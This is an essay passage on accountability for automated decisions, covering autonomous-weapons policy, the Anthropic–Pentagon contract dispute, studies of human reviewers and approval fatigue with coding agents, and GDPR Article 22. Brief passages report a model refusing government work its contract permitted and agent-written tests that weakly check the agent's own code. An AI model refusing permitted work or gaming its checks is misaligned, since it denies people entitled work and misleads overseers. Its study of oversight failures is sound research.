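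One strike that Elish examines shows how hard it can be to direct those questions. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. Analysts in Florida interpreted the video, a commander on the ground approved an attack, and helicopter crews carried it out. The passengers were civilians, and the US military estimated that up to 23 died. Its investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, called the drone crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional, but also found failings in the command posts. This was a problem of many hands, in which each group depended on what another told it. It was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because no machine chose the target.

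### What people mean by "autonomous"

Negotiations about military robots are harder because the parties use "autonomy" in different senses. Philosophers usually mean a person's ability to govern herself according to reasons, which many of them treat as a condition of moral responsibility. Engineers mean something narrower. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Military planners may care most about savings. In 2010 the Air Force's chief scientist promoted autonomous systems as a way to increase capability with fewer staff and at lower cost.

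Someone who confuses these meanings may think that a planner who wants a smaller crew is ordering a machine that chooses its own aims. Responsibility then looks like the problem Matthias described, in which we must blame either the machine or nobody. On the engineers' definition, people programmed the boundaries, and others can ask them why they chose them.

Suppose an army launches a small aircraft that circles for two hours and attacks any military radar it detects within 50 kilometres. Engineers would call it autonomous because nobody approves each attack. If it destroys a civilian airport's radar, a forum can ask who wrote the description of a military radar, who tested it against civilian ones and who decided that the aircraft could be used near the airport. Even if the system had learned to recognise radars and made an unpredictable error, someone still decided to let it search 50 kilometres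 rather than five.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

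US officials have told other governments that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not have to mean manual control. A person therefore does not have to approve every shot. A captain can exercise judgement by deciding when to switch on a ship's missile defence, which then picks out incoming missiles faster than any sailor could.

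Other requirements make the phrase less vague. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing and follow clear procedures to switch it on and off.

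Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project.
2. Before the forces receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering.

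Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including certain defences of bases and ships against sudden attack, if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review.

The reviews help satisfy the tracing condition of meaningful human control, since they identify people who approved the weapon and should have known how it behaved in tests. However, all the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. The directive is also department policy rather than a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

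The department does not seem to have announced a revision since 2023, but its definitions are still disputed. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update rather than an overhaul, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unannounced change to its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, according to a Bloomberg investigation in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the undersea scale, that is roughly the move from level 5, where the machine waits for approval, to level 6 or beyond. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told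 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement covers present practice and does not rule out the future anticipated in the doctrine. The department is also planning for that future. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December 2026 on preparations for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

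### The UN talks

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States disagree about whether they also need rules written for weapons whose operators may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

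The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that plan, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though it is at war.

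States also bargain over how to word the requirement for human involvement. The United States has long preferred "judgment", the term in its own directive, while many other states and campaigners want "control". In May 2025 the chair of the expert group circulated a draft that combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack. Those limits are more useful than the phrase because an inspector can more easily check whether a weapon was confined to an area than whether judgement was "context-appropriate". The experts later reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

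The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The proposal failed because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision, as the Associated Press explained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

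They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

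Both reactions are reasonable. The group has gained a mandate to write an instrument, but the states that build the most advanced weapons can still block binding rules in 2028. Some observers and former officers therefore suggest negotiating outside the convention. The willing majority could then finish a treaty, but the treaty would not bind the countries that stayed away.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

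There is no treaty, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a supplier's contract can be the only limit the military does not set for itself. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over two such limits. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin recorded them as undisputed.

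US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract allowed the defence department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

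In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That is an engineering claim, which Anthropic was well placed to make because it had built and tested the model, but it may stop being true as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. That argument is partly about what the law ought to forbid, which an AI company has no special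 authority to decide.

The department argued that commanders must be able to rely on software for any lawful task. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, the company said the department would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the usage policy. The department's worry is still understandable, because Anthropic may have offered exceptions as a concession, but a commander would take this to mean that she might have to call a company during a battle.

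On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, but he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

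On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The department formally issued the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a rival accepted

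OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. By OpenAI's account, the contract allowed all lawful purposes and barred the department from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would also keep its own safety filters in place. Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

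He was a competitor who had just lost the work, so his verdict on the filters deserves some caution. But the contract language is visibly weak where no statute applies, because a ban tied to department policy is then only as strict as Directive 3000.09, which the department can revise. Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same after such a revision, and the department objected to them because it could not change them.

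### Whose limit should count?

The case for the government rests on accountability. Hegseth answers to the president, Congress and the courts, and voters can remove the president, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would also have to track which tools they could use for each mission.

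Anthropic declined to supply one product for autonomous weapons, but it did not claim a veto over such weapons in general. The department could use another company's model or build its own. Sellers commonly set conditions of use, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. A developer may also know about failures that the buyer has not seen. If it sold a model for a purpose it believed to be unsafe and people died as a result, its responsibility would be hard to dispute.

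The word "veto" is fairer once a customer depends on the product. The department gave itself six months to replace Claude, so Anthropic's refusal would have had more force in the middle of a war than before the first contract. But the limits were in the terms from the start, before the department came to depend on Claude, and the department, not Anthropic, reopened them.

Legality is also an imprecise limit, because many questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons are not covered by a specific statute, and the department's own lawyers answer them first. A company's terms are no more democratic than those lawyers' answers, and the company can change them too. Congress could limit both uses by law, which would bind the department whichever supplier it chose.

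### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The first lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier where an adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this description. The department had dropped its claim that the company could access deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She permanently blocked the designation, but MeriTalk noted that the department could still choose another vendor.

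The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic's motives did not matter, though the judges accepted that they might be noble. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

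In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Judge Lin stressed that the disputed terms were contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, whereas the appeals court pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column that favours the ruling, cites evidence that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages. A model's training can lead it to refuse a task that the contract permits, so the department had a real reason to want assurance. But the department also tests each new model before use,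 and Lin found no explanation in its record of why those tests would not be enough.

The majority's reading is also very broad. Every supplier arranges or controls how its product works, so Anthropic argues that the ruling covers almost every government contractor. A supplier's warning about a limit seems to matter, since a buyer who knows in advance can arrange for a second system. That would weaken a reply the majority could make, that a commander whose software refuses a task is no better off for having been warned.

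The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions about the other statute. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms.

The appeals court's ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request because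 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

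## Human review: approving, correcting and stopping

Many of the arrangements described so far end with a person checking what the machine proposes. The bank's clerk looks at the large loans, the traveller decides whether her agent may spend more on the hotel, and a commander confirms a target. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and some other laws require a person to make the decision. These arrangements depend on the person noticing when the machine is wrong, and researchers can test whether people do.

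A reviewer may approve an action before it happens, correct an output, or stop a system that is already working. Approval gives her the most control in principle, because nothing happens until she agrees, but it also takes the most time. Stopping takes little time until something goes wrong. She then has to notice the problem quickly, and stopping the system may leave a job half finished, with only some of a database's records moved, for example.

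### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the bank's program recommends refusing a large loan. To review the recommendation, the clerk needs the applicant's file and some idea of why the program recommended refusal, since a score alone doesn't give her any reasons to assess. She also needs time to read the file, enough training to judge it, and the authority to grant the loan anyway. If she has to write a justification whenever she departs from the recommendation, but never when she follows it, she has less authority in practice because agreeing is less work.

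Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective human oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts. The overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power) and know enough to recognise a problem and deal with it (epistemic access). She must also be in control of her own conduct, so not exhausted or drunk (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A bank can write the first two conditions into a procedure, but the other two depend on how it treats its staff.

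It is easy to underestimate how much human review depends on the time allowed for it. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases or worked out where the AI tended to give undeserved points. The researchers set the time limit in this study, but an employer who sets a daily quota also limits how closely reviewers can check each decision.

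Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a clerk's signature on every file doesn't show that the bank's oversight works. The paper describes three ways oversight can work, each more demanding than the last. The person can take over when the machine fails, detect and override its errors, or rely on it selectively enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

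### The arithmetic of review

A simple model shows when checking for errors helps. The machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and puts them right, but she also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. The remaining error consists of the mistakes she missed and the ones she introduced:

remaining error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

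Take a reviewer who catches half of the errors (*d* = 0.5) and spoils one correct output in a hundred (*f* = 0.01). For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 (5.9%) |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 (3.45%) |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 (1.98%) |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 (1.49%) |

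When the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the clerk's review removes about two fifths of the errors. At 2%, reviewing 10,000 outputs removes a net two errors, and at 1%, review increases the number of errors. Review helps only if the machine's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of errors the clerk corrects and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. Here that threshold is just under 2%. If a bank improves its program and keeps the same clerk, her review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes, even though she works as well as before.

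The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the reviewer looks at all of them, and that she finds the right answer whenever she spots an error. It also holds *d* and *f* constant while *e* changes, which is doubtful. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may come to expect none and look less carefully, so *d* may fall as the machine improves. *f* may fall too, because she overrules less. If she ends up approving everything, both are zero and the remaining error is *e*, so her review neither reduces accuracy nor protects anyone from the machine's errors.

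Reviewing fewer outputs can leave fewer errors. Suppose the machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and 150 of them are among 1,000 cases that it marks as uncertain. If the same reviewer checks only those 1,000, she catches 75 errors and introduces eight or nine. About 134 errors remain, compared with 198 when she checks everything, and she does a tenth of the work. This depends on the machine marking the right cases, and the 50 errors in the cases it doesn't mark will go uncaught.

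### When some errors cost more

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Suppose that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, always because it misses a bleed, and that when the radiologist wrongly overrules it, the only harm is that a healthy patient has another scan. If a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the harm in 10,000 cases without review is 200 × 50 = 10,000 units. With review, there are 100 missed bleeds and 98 unnecessary scans, so the harm is 100 × 50 + 98 = 5,098 units. Review nearly halves the harm, although it only reduces the number of errors from 200 to 198.

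More generally, review is worth having when *e* × *d* × (cost of a missed error) exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f* × (cost of a wrong overruling) plus the cost of the reviewer's time per output. A hospital could therefore find review worthwhile when a film-recommendation service with the same error rates would not.

An average detection rate can also hide a reviewer's failure to catch serious errors. Suppose 20 of the tool's 200 errors are serious and 180 are minor. A reviewer who catches 98 minor errors and two serious ones still has a *d* of 0.5, but she misses 18 of the 20 serious ones. This is realistic because a wrong date in a report is easier to see than a faint bleed. The hospital therefore has to measure the detection rate for serious errors separately.

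### Following bad advice and overruling good advice

In 1999, long before current AI, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed more of the events that the computer failed to announce than participants who worked without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. The researchers called the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias.

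In a second experiment, published in 2000, some participants were told that they would have to account for their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This supports Nissenbaum's hope that people who expect to answer for an outcome take more care beforehand. It does not show how long that care lasts, since laboratory participants have to keep it up for only one session.

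A larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game in which each received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality.

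In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third had a fair program and a third had a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its program might lead to discrimination. All participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair programs than the discriminatory ones. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with a fair program showed no gender preference, and those with a generic program discriminated against women. When a program graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the program.

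Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. The distinction makes little difference to the rejected applicants. Frequent overruling protects people only if the reviewer picks the right cases to overrule. In the model, a reviewer who overrules correct and incorrect outputs equally often, at a rate *x*, changes the error rate from *e* to *e* + *x*(1 − 2*e*), which is worse than no review whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

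The experiment does not measure *d* and *f* directly, because it is unclear what the professionals should have counted as an error. In the researchers' checks, the generic programs predicted performance correctly 91 to 92% of the time and the fair programs 84.5% of the time. A participant who followed the discriminatory advice did what the researchers paid her to do. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

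The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this conclusion for reviewers whose pay depends on something other than preventing discrimination. Nobody has yet shown how the same professionals would perform if they were assigned and paid to prevent it.

### Whether reviewers feel responsible

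Designers sometimes help a reviewer by removing her worst options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, investigated whether this also reduces her sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, the screen showed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action. In the last round, however, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

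Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash, and less as if they had caused it, than those who had two, four or six actions to choose from. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between those three groups. The participants with one action did not hold the developer more responsible in turn, so some of the responsibility was felt by no one and assigned to no one.

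The safety benefit followed the same pattern. People with one option inevitably made better decisions than the rest, but those with two did no better than those with six. In this task, restricting people's options improved safety only when it left them no choice. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether rules should require human oversight in a design where the person contributes so little.

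They also suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against "pseudo-choices", which let a person press a button without deciding anything. The warning is needed because, in their own study, people with two buttons felt as responsible as people with six, although the AI had already ruled out most of the alternatives. A company could therefore get an operator to accept blame just by adding a second button. The operator's feeling of responsibility is poor evidence that she had control. Whether it would be fair to blame her still depends on what she knew and what she could have done.

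### Review as a daily job

Most experiments with reviewers are short, but professional reviewers do the work for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between the course's AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The students produced 2,493 interactions in that time, so most went unread.

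The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they did the work and found the load manageable, but they called the work "boring" and "tedious". They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and mostly the comments didn't. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the team used them only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors also didn't know exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another.

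In the same week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their work had any effect. Eight people used the new interface for about three weeks, a trial too small and short to establish how much such features help.

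Faas and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that a better screen cannot make up for an arrangement in which nobody acts on the reviewer's comments. It also can't supply a standard of good behaviour, so the teaching team, or whoever deploys or develops the system, has to choose one and take responsibility for it. This matters for measurement as well as morale, because nobody can work out what share of errors a reviewer catches until someone has defined an error. If nobody does, each reviewer sets policy alone in each conversation and may later have to answer for it.

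### Approving what AI agents do

Software developers now do this kind of work every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs for the user. For a long time, it required users by default to approve each command or file change, which put them at or below the "approver" level of Feng and colleagues' scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

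Neither figure shows by itself that users are careless. If 3% of the agent's requests are bad, a user who refuses exactly those approves 97% of requests, and so does a user who refuses 3% at random. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model's assumption that *d* is constant is thus wrong, which matters for design because a company can make review worse by asking people to review more requests.

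The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also commissioned the study and published it to support its decision to stop asking users, by default, to approve each action on several of its plans. An independent group should repeat the study. Still, the result would have to be very wrong for such approval to be a reliable safeguard.

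Users treat an agent's plans differently from its commands, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This is not a detection rate, because a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach. But plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted, so they have more reason to read them.

Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

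Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. That is plausible and would be a sensible response to the failure of step-by-step approval, but the figures don't show that the interruptions catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the steps alone.

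People are also less involved in harder tasks. When Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic explains that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Part of the checking then depends on the agent. Claude Code, for example, paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that an agent may not pause at the right moments, and the pauses help only if it does.

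The company sells agents that can work unattended, so it has an interest in how these numbers look. It used Claude to classify the conversations, and privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying data. It could not see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere. Nearly half of the agent actions in its wider sample were in software engineering, where people can usually test a result and go back to an earlier version, whereas a clerk who approves benefit payments may be unable to do either.

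Interviews give a better idea of what the checking consists of. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them every day. These developers did four kinds of oversight:

- They restricted the agent before giving it a task.
- They worked out a plan with it.
- They watched it while it ran.
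- They reviewed the result.

Counting only approvals and interruptions misses the first two, which may be more useful because they happen while mistakes are still easy to correct.

The developers found it hard to review agent-written code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves time, but they cover only what somebody thought to check, and they are even weaker evidence if the agent wrote them. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the findings may not hold for other firms. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and people with less would probably find the review harder.

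### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that relying on them to do so causes harm. An agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by saying that an official reviews every decision. The review makes the algorithm look safe enough to use, and makes the official the obvious person to blame when it fails. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

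Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. They reply that organisations can design oversight better, which requires assigning the task explicitly, training the people who do it and giving them time, information and a way to intervene. They also want several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a developer watches the tool's results across many patients and retrains it if those results get worse, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

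The extra layers address a weakness in case-by-case review. No single refused loan shows that a program turns down women more often than men, so the clerk could study every file carefully and miss a pattern that an analyst looking at thousands of decisions could find. Much of the evidence that people are poor overseers concerns reviewers of single outputs, so we can infer little from it about how well the analyst would do.

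Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They also do not say what should happen when an organisation cannot meet those conditions. Green's position is stronger on this point because it places the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. A list of conditions protects people only if failing to meet them can stop a system from going into use. Otherwise the agency can fill in the list and cite it to justify the system, just as it cited the official's oversight.

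An organisation can test its own review by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch, as in Anthropic's study. It can also have a second expert check a sample of the cases where the reviewers overruled the machine. It would have to repeat these checks after some months, and at the end of the day as well as the start. If a bank learns that its clerk catches one planted error in seven, it can no longer honestly present her as the safeguard, and she can cite the result if she is blamed for errors she missed.

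## Rules that a person must decide

Some laws require organisations to involve a person in a decision. France restricted fully automated decisions in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. These laws rest on the assumption that people are better protected when a human decides. Green's survey of oversight policies gives reason to doubt this, but the laws also give the people affected enforceable rights.

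### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, whereas a film recommendation would be too minor to count.

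An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's rights and interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or on a person's consent, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or religion. Someone who badly needs a loan may have little choice but to consent, so her rights after the decision probably protect her more than the consent does.

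Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the bank's clerk decides on a loan herself, the rejected applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand a second look. Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot escape the article with token human involvement, such as having a clerk click through the program's refusals. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is less strict. It describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", which leaves unclear whether such a click counts as intervention.

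### When a credit score is the decision

A lender may also buy the automated part of a decision from another company. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

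If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to give OQ a useful explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It checked three conditions:

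1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

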